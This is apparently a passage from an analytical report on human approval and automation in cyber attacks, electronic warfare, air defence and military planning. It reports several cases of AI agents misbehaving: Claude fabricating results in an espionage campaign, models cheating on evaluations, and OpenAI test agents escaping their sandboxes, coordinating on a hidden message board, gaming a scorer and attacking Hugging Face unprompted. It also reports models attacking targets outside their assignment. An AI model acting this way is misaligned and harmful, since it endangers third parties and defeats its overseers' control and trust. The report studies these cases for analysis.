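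By Amdahl's law, these attackers would have gained little speed from removing the human. Even if the operator spent ten minutes on approval for each hour of machine work, the largest share Anthropic's ranges allow, he would account for a seventh of the time, and removing him would make the phase only about 17% faster. At the other extreme, he accounts for less than 1%. The ranges cover only the operator's own work, so they exclude any delays while he slept. But a second shift of operators would remove those delays and keep the approvals.

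The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's account deserves some caution because the company sees only what happens on its own systems and has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it polices them. It inferred the AI's share of the work from the volume and rhythm of requests, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the figure among security specialists. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. If the account is broadly right, a rival state's hackers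 have already automated coordination but kept the approvals because approving steps took little effort and was useful.

### Simulated attacks

Newer models need less supervision, at least in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

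In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

In these runs a single model chose the steps, carried them out without an operator approving them, and dealt with the results. The scores count completed steps, but they don't measure how long an attack took or whether an alert defender would have stopped it. Later, in July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to rely heavily on any single score.

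Other states may not be far behind. AISI also found in 2026 that the best models that anyone can download, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. A state with such a model on its own computers can run it without a company like Anthropic monitoring its requests or closing its accounts.

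### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents coordinating a real attack happened by accident, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

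Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which should have kept them from communicating with each other. The agents found a way to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. No person had assigned the agents their roles or built a coordinator for them.

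Even with that coordination, the attack took days. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving rather cautiously.

No analyst could approve a separate response to each of 17,600 actions, but one decision to revoke a stolen password blocks every later action that depends on it. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials without knowing who was attacking. When OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security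 conference.

OpenAI had far longer to prevent the attack. The behaviour behind it first appeared in the company's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report (2026) concludes that the automatic guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A fairly simple automatic check would have helped, but so would a person following up on a warning within a few weeks.

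### Automating the defence

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton recommends automatic containment in the minutes after a break-in. Software would isolate a compromised machine, block malicious traffic or withdraw suspicious access without waiting for a person, as long as the action was on a pre-approved list and the evidence passed a set threshold. The firm's report, as summarised by ExecutiveBiz, also recommends leaving complex investigations and strategic decisions to people. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to the US government, and its recommendations are advice rather than trial results.

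The arithmetic still supports using standing rules for the clearest alerts. If the rules handled 5 of the analyst's 15 alerts an hour, those responses would take seconds. Her queue would also shorten, so she would get through the other ten faster, and the share that took longer than 29 minutes would fall from 9% to under 1%. The software will sometimes isolate a healthy server, but that is tolerable if she can quickly reconnect it.

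The US Army has so far been more cautious with AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said at a conference in Washington in October 2026 that all work is currently "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The command uses AI to operate, secure, defend and attack networks. It gives each agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role, and the teams of agents check in with the human team every day. Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised.

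That is pre-delegation one task at a time, and it hasn't prevented large gains in speed. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He gave no details, so the comparison may be favourable to the agent. But even with an extra day of checking, the job would take three days instead of six months. A daily check-in would be too slow to stop an intruder who spreads in half an hour, so the board would have to authorise some action in advance.

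### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a reason to doubt that speed decides cyber conflict. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that attackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect, and control over it. To turn someone else's system against its owner, attackers must find a weakness and learn how the system behaves without being discovered. If they hurry, they learn less, so the effect is likely to be weaker or less predictable. If they want a larger effect, they must prepare for longer or accept a greater risk of losing control.

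Maschmeyer draws his evidence from Russian operations against Ukraine. Hackers spent more than six months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks before cutting off electricity to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, and the power was back within hours. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did far more damage, which the White House put at about $10 billion worldwide, but it spread well beyond Ukraine, including to companies in Russia. This evidence suggests that an attacker who has prepared for months would gain very little by saving a few minutes on approval.

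AI could weaken the trade-off by shortening the preparation. GTG-1002's software mapped networks and sorted stolen data in hours, and the models in AISI's tests finished a job that would take experts 20 hours. The industrial control simulation matters more here, because learning an unfamiliar industrial system is the kind of work that slowed the attacks on Ukraine's power supply. But the simulation is easier than a real attack, because a model can attempt it ten times, whereas a power company's staff may notice the first mistake. Moving fast also makes an intruder easier to notice. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

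AI agents currently look worst on control. OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being asked to. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which it had switched off the cyber safeguards on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A state that released such an agent in a crisis would risk hitting a neutral country's hospital, or an enemy system it had meant to leave alone.

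AI seems to weaken the trade-off between speed and intensity but, for now, to make control harder. GTG-1002's operators stayed involved at the points where a mistake would have hurt them most, and other attackers who care about control have good reason to do the same. Attackers who don't care, as with NotPetya, can drop the approvals. Better models may also make control easier. Defenders have less to worry about because they own the networks they act on, need no secrecy, and can test their rules beforehand.

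However, an attack that takes a long time to prepare can still happen quickly. Mandiant describes ransomware crews that gain control of the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual servers on one host, and can then lock all of those servers at once. They often find and delete the backups first. Defenders may have days or weeks to find such a crew, but once it acts, no analyst can coordinate a response in time, and a faster coordinator might not manage it either. Mandiant recommends keeping copies of the most important systems offline or in a form that nobody can alter.

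## Who coordinates when electronic attack or a missile leaves only seconds?

When a missile or an enemy radar leaves only seconds, software coordinates the response, as it has on warships since about 1980. Each controller is narrow, with a fixed aim, such as destroying anything that flies at the ship fast enough, and a short list of actions. This fits poorly with the argument from machine-speed conflict, which predicts that the need for speed leads to general agents. The slower work around these fights, from rewriting threat data to granting permission to use a frequency, still depends on people.

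### Four layers of electronic warfare

An aircraft flying near enemy radars depends on decisions that take anywhere from microseconds to months. The times below are rough and vary with the equipment.

| Layer | Typical time | Who coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a signal | Microseconds to milliseconds | Hardware and fixed software |
| Choosing a countermeasure | Up to seconds | Software with a stored library, sometimes with the crew's consent |
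| Managing many transmitters | Seconds to tens of minutes | People with software, and some automated prototypes |
| Updating the threat library | Hours to months | Specialists with software |

Electronic attack can require timing too fast for any person. A radar measures distance by timing its echo, and each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the measured distance. A modern jammer can record the radar's pulse and send back a copy. If it holds the copy for 10 microseconds, the radar shows a false aircraft 1.5 kilometres behind the real one. If a pilot had to press a button to send the copy, a reaction time of a fifth of a second would put the false aircraft 30,000 kilometres behind.

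The aircraft's software chooses a countermeasure by comparing the pulses it receives with a library of known radars. Each entry has a prepared response, such as noise, false echoes or a cloud of metal strips called chaff. The crew can often decide beforehand how much to leave to the software. The ALE-47, which releases chaff and flares from many American aircraft, has an automatic mode that picks and releases the countermeasure, and a semi-automatic mode that picks it but needs the pilot's consent to release it.

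The third layer most resembles the ministry's problem because it combines many tools with different jobs. A force's radios, radars and jammers share the same frequencies, so someone has to decide which transmits where and when, or the jammers will jam their own side's signals. The defence company RTX (2026) says that current tools for sharing frequencies between military radars and commercial 5G networks can take tens of minutes to detect interference, negotiate a new allocation and reconfigure the radios. It is building a prototype to move the 5G traffic within seconds. The finished system would follow preset rules with little human involvement. But an enemy, unlike a phone company, wants to cause interference.

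Two other companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, are working on the wartime version. *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a simulation with real hardware in which software combined threat data from several drones into one picture, which a drone then used to choose where to operate and how to manoeuvre. By July, a flight test had followed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* ("Drones have begun making decisions without a human"), which relays L3Harris's claim that the drones found and countered threats by themselves. Companies usually stage demonstrations they expect to succeed, so these tests are weak evidence of how the drones would handle an enemy trying to confuse them. They do show that companies are trying to automate this layer too.

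### How a jammer learns to counter an unknown radar

A library doesn't help against a radar that isn't in it, so DARPA set up two programmes that aimed to devise countermeasures during the encounter instead of in a laboratory afterwards. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), begun in 2010, dealt with unfamiliar radio communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), begun in 2012, dealt with unfamiliar radars.

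An ARC-type system first separates the unknown radar's pulses from other signals by their frequency, length, timing and direction. It then infers what the radar is doing. A beam that sweeps past every few seconds suggests a search, while a rapid, steady stream of pulses suggests that the radar is tracking the aircraft for a missile. The software picks or builds a countermeasure, transmits it, and monitors the radar's response. If the radar returns to searching, the countermeasure probably worked. If it keeps tracking, the software records a failure and tries something else.

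Suppose the jammer has eight techniques, only one of which works, and needs half a second to test each. Trying them in random order takes 2.25 seconds on average and 4 seconds at worst. If experience with similar radars lets the software put the right technique among the first two it tries, the search takes at most one second.

The jammer's weak point is its feedback. It has no access to the enemy's radar screen, so it has to infer whether the jamming worked. A radar crew that knew this could pretend to lose the aircraft and train the jammer to rely on a technique that doesn't work.

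The jammer learns which technique breaks a radar's track, but it doesn't choose whether to break the track or do something else, so this learning doesn't make it a general agent. A controller that took time to make such choices might well respond too late.

Fielded equipment seems to lag behind the research. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, said in mid-2024 that boxes at the front that decide and act on their own were "still a few years away". Breaking Defense gives two reasons. Retraining the algorithms takes racks of servers, which don't fit under a wing, and a single aircraft may not pick up an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it.

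A jammer called Angry Kitten illustrates the resulting division of labour. It began as a training aid that imitated enemy jamming, and the US military is now preparing it for combat. DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026) explains that the jammer uses dedicated hardware for speed and software for complex decisions. When an enemy changes its radar tactics, government programmers write the new response in days, compared with months when the work had to go through a contractor.

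### Updating the threat library

The Air Force's effort to update its libraries faster shows how much time an organisation can save while keeping people involved. Koslov said in 2023 that F-15s and B-52s received updates every three months, and he set a goal of three hours. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a front-line unit sends its recordings to the wing, where specialists and AI algorithms analyse the new signal and work out how to retune existing equipment. They then produce a Mission Data File, the updated set of known threats and countermeasures, formatted for each kind of system.

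Nine months later, Koslov said the wing could meet the deadline for more than half of the roughly 70 systems it supports. He based this on the wing's first internal exercise, Rapid Raven. Air Combat Command, the wing's parent organisation, says the exercise began when the wing received an emergency request about a new and complex emitter. The three hours therefore exclude the time a front-line unit needs to notice and report the signal, which could be long if the enemy is also attacking communications.

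AI doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the improvement. Koslov and other officers credited simpler procedures as well as technology, and an Army colonel complained about how long data takes to pass between systems with different levels of secrecy. In December 2024 Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, went to a trade show to look for tools to automate the reprogramming and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "not sold yet" (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). By September 2025 the wing had halved its reprogramming time in some cases, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025).

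A ten-minute human approval takes up less than 6% of a three-hour cycle. Removing it would save far less time than the wing has already saved by other means.

### Permission to use a frequency

The longest waits come before a unit transmits. Users on the same frequency can disrupt each other, so the Pentagon has to coordinate with other agencies and private companies, as GAO's *DOD and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Should Improve External Collaboration* (2026) explains. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, says authorisation can take 75 to 180 days.

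DIU's *Project Spectrum Strike* is a $2 million prize challenge for software that would cut the wait to under five days. AI agents would read the application forms, apply each agency's rules, model the likely interference and route the request. They would approve low-risk requests automatically under human supervision and send high-risk ones to a human reviewer. Units could request routine activities from an approved library with one click. In September 2026 the software company Xtremis (2026) announced that it had won the challenge.

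DIU requires the software to have a 0% false negative rate for critical interference with flight safety or satellite navigation, meaning it must never let such a case through. No trial can confirm a rate of exactly zero. Even if the software caught every case in a test with 300 dangerous requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

Spectrum Strike would use AI agents to speed up permission to transmit, a process that takes months. It wouldn't choose a jamming technique in a fight. The jammer, which has only microseconds to act, relies on fixed hardware.

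Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's autumn 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment also aims to discourage administrative delay. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) covers the version dated 5 November, in which Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use the equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The changes Vincent describes concern legal staff. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

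*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the first version, of 28 September, already required approvers to treat delay as an operational risk. Under that version, according to ExecutiveGov, legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and a requester who has heard nothing for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office. Approvers must also issue interim permission when tests point to low or manageable risk. The chief information officer is to support Spectrum Strike and recommend ways to speed up frequency approvals.

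Considering the risk of delay is sensible, since a base without a working jammer is exposed while it waits for approval. But the memo makes refusing a request more work than approving it, because an official who refuses has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force. That could lead to the cursory approvals that Hill and Gerras expect from overloaded officers.

The memo does not let software decide whether to engage a drone. According to ExecutiveGov, it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. The Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes guidance from December 2025 that gives commanders on the ground discretion to act against drones. The Pentagon has responded to a fast threat by shortening administrative processes that took months and delegating authority to people nearer the drones.

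### Automatic air defence, from SAGE to Phalanx

Air defenders began handing coordination to computers in the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which the US Air Force operated from 1958 until the early 1980s, sent radar data over telephone lines to large computers. The computers combined the data into tracks and displayed them. Operators decided which tracks were hostile and assigned weapons. The computer then calculated the interception course and could steer a fighter by sending commands to its autopilot. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, so the operators had time to choose the targets.

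Missiles cut the time a ship's crew has to respond to an attack. A missile flying 5 metres above the sea comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres from a ship whose radar stands 20 metres up. At 300 metres a second it arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 850 metres a second in about half a minute. The crew can approve a response in that time if they are ready. The last line of defence is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980. It reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, so it has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one.

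In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun searches for objects, assesses whether they are threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether to fire again. It may engage anything whose speed and course fall within its preset limits, and it doesn't check whether the object is friendly. The crew switches this mode on under the captain's authority, and can instead keep the gun in a manual mode, in which it recommends firing and waits. In February 1991, another ship's Phalanx in automatic mode fired at chaff released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, US officials told CNN.

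Aegis, which coordinates the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, gives commanders finer control. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studied the system for his 2018 book *Army of None*, describes four settings, ranging from manual, in which people conduct each engagement, to "Auto-Special", in which the ship fires at anything that meets set conditions unless someone stops it. The crew writes those conditions as rules about characteristics such as a detected object's speed, altitude and heading. They can prepare different rules for different threats, and the captain decides when to activate them.

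Errors can also happen under manual control. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, on its captain's decision, shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship.

Phalanx and Aegis fully qualify as automated coordinators. A larger attack gives them more to calculate but few new kinds of decision to make. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten incoming missiles in 3,628,800 ways, too many for any officer to compare. But if the software has a score for each interceptor against each missile, a standard algorithm can find the best set of pairings in a fraction of a second. It would be evidence against such narrow controllers if a defence with only seconds to respond failed because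 its rules were too limited, and a system that planned more freely would have succeeded.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, can fire automatically or require its crew to approve each launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004.

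The board found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request, most likely because its equipment had failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

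A person was therefore in the loop but had little basis for correcting the machine. Better information or a slower decision would have helped. But the crew couldn't know at the time that waiting would help, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

Later that month, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. On 2 April a Patriot unit near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the unit had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the launchers were on standby when an officer gave the order to make them ready. The officer hadn't ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could.

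A January 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

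Those numbers make even a rare error dangerous. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms over the campaign, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would be for friendly aircraft. If the same software faced hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, its alarms would almost always be correct.

The board also blamed poor identification equipment, which exercises had already shown to be a weakness, and a lack of data links between air-defence units. The batteries were fast enough in 2003, but they lacked reliable information about who was flying towards them. The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

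### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, software steers some attack drones during the last seconds of flight because jamming cuts off the pilot. A pilot usually steers by the drone's video feed, and often loses the picture as the drone descends towards a target with a jammer nearby. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone into it.

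In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need between one and two drones per hit instead of almost seven. The figures come from wartime experience rather than a controlled trial, so other differences between the drones or their crews may explain part of the gap. The technology still attracted large orders. In July 2025, the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

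In most of these attacks, a person still chooses the target. But Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Even if that is true, the V2U is still a narrow system that looks for certain kinds of object and flies into one.

A human pilot is quick enough to steer these drones, so the pressure to automate comes from jamming that breaks the link between pilot and drone. Armies can also protect the link. Both sides fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot can keep control until impact, but the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break.

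## How far have armed forces automated planning and targeting?

The US armed forces have automated much of the work of finding targets and drafting plans, but officially people still choose the plan and order the strike. In Air Force trials, software drafted plans in seconds, while a staff took a quarter of an hour, though some of the software's plans would not have worked. US commanders also use systems that connect databases and tools people once had to consult one by one, so software does part of the coordination even when a person makes the final decision. China's armed forces want similar systems, but outsiders know much less about what they have fielded.

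### The first two DASH trials

Since 2025 the Air Force has tested planning software in two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Programmers write a tool on the spot. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try it on simulated problems and tell the programmers what is wrong with it. The crews also work through problems without the tools, for comparison. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the early trials focused on one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

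DASH-1 dealt with what a crew can do about something it has detected. Four companies and one military team built tools to work out which actions were permissible, possible and desirable (ExecutiveGov, 2025). Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed.

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which is the result quoted most often. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in time per option at 400-fold. But Colonel John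 Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. These figures differ too much for either to be a safe basis for predicting how much time a real headquarters would save.

Claude also said that not all the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather. Such errors are worse than absurd ones because only an expert who takes some time over the plan will notice them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews, so the crews evidently made mistakes too. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. That is encouraging for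 a tool built in two weeks, but it also means that one mistake in the code spoiled at least a fifth of the recommendations. Human planners are less likely to repeat an error so regularly.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who gave each one a minute would need five hours to read the options for a single problem. In practice she would look at the top few, so the software's ranking would determine which options she considered. Suppose she reads the top three from a tool whose plans are valid 70% of the time, and the ranking doesn't favour valid plans. There is a 97% chance that at least one is valid but a 34% chance that all three are, so she still has to work out which plans are valid.

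### The 97% result in DASH-3

The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. For instance, a bomber might approach a target from several directions, and each route would need its own tankers, jammers and reconnaissance. Seven teams again built the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the Air Force's finding that people typically took around 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

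Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training, so the 48% doesn't show what experienced planners achieve in their own jobs. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also included investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a Navy ship that had lost power. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, an hour for the problems, and unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that people often forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure.

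The software used the same briefing, but the company behind the 97% result had first cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. Neither the 19-minute nor the one-minute figure includes the time it takes.

The Air Force published the best tool's score but not the other six tools' scores. The highest of seven scores tends to overstate how good that tool is, even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose that each tool really gets 85% of its plans right and that the evaluators judge 20 plans from each (both numbers are invented). The best tool would then score 95% or more about three times in four, by luck alone. A commander choosing a tool needs to know whether the top scorer would keep its lead in a second trial.

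Even so, the result is probably not just a product of the set-up. Attacks do force officers to solve unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (confident but false outputs from an AI model), although The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported hallucinations in the Air Force's tests.

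The trials also ended once someone had a plan. Nobody flew the missions, so the trials did not test whether the tanker would have arrived on time or whether the pilots would have understood the order. Human operators added the effects of weather by hand. The validity score also does not measure whether the information in the scenario is correct. If an enemy puts out a decoy radar, a tool can choose the right missile for a real radar and produce a plan that counts as tactically valid, even though it would only destroy the decoy.

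Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. The steps surely don't all take equally long, but if they did, eliminating this one would shorten the whole process by only about 8%. To save more time, the Air Force has to automate other steps too, and then something has to pass the work between them.

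### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a trial called MASH, the "Multi" version of DASH, which joined the decisions from the first three trials into a single workflow, with tools from different companies at each stage. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommends actions a crew can take against a target, the second ranks the capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third adds the supporting forces. If an enemy radar appeared, for example, the first tool might recommend jamming it or destroying it. The second might rank a jamming aircraft above a cyber team for the jamming and pick a missile for the strike. The third would add the tankers and escorts.

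The Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator" to carry data from one company's tool to the next, the work that the ministry's analyst did by hand when she copied the detector's findings into the flaw finder. The orchestrator is therefore an automated coordinator, though a simple one. According to the Air Force's description of the trial, people had settled the order of the three decisions beforehand, and the orchestrator's job was to make sure that each tool could read the previous one's output, which doesn't require software that sets its own steps.

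The gain was much smaller than 400-fold. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool the team completed five or six in that time. That is still about ten minutes each, although the tools in the earlier trials had answered in under a minute. People presumably spent the rest of the time reading, choosing and correcting. The team had also had an extra week of practice. The figures are one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reported on the trial.

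That analysis matters more for a chain of tools than for a single one. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and a mistake in any of them ruins the plan, only 73% of plans will be sound. A person checking the output after each stage could catch some errors before they spread, but the checks would restore part of the delay that the orchestrator had removed.

Ohlund still sees the tools as staff officers who prepare options for a general. He pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a cyberattack or an action in space. Software could take a minute to assemble a plan that draws on four services, but the plan might then wait for four commanders to agree to it. The Air Force could shorten that wait by granting authority in advance, without improving the software.

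Another DASH trial, in July 2026, also used the orchestrator. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or validity. The aim had shifted, however. Ohlund said that the experiments had focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does, and that crews now faced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems test judgement better than the earlier ones did, but they are harder to score because evaluators may disagree about which plan was right.

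### The Maven Smart System

The trial tools are prototypes, but the Maven Smart System is in daily use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts find objects of interest in drone video. The data company Palantir is now its main software contractor. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Maven combines feeds from sensors and intelligence agencies in one display, where users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results. The Joint Staff and the regional commands use it, and NATO bought a version in 2025.

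Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quoted in Dawn's *AI at war*, calls Maven "essentially an overlay" on satellite pictures, intelligence on enemy troops and information on where friendly forces are. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. An officer who once found a vehicle in one program, looked up nearby aircraft in another and typed the coordinates into a third can now do all of this on one screen.

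Much of Maven's speed may come from this integration rather than from machines judging whom to attack. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. A cell of about 20 people matched the output of the roughly 2,000 who had handled targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps set itself a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people divided that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to confirm the identity of a tank in a desert but far too little to establish who lives in a house.

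### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that would take over more of the officer's role. It is part of the AI strategy the department adopted that January. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller maker of software for coordinating AI agents, provide the network's foundations.

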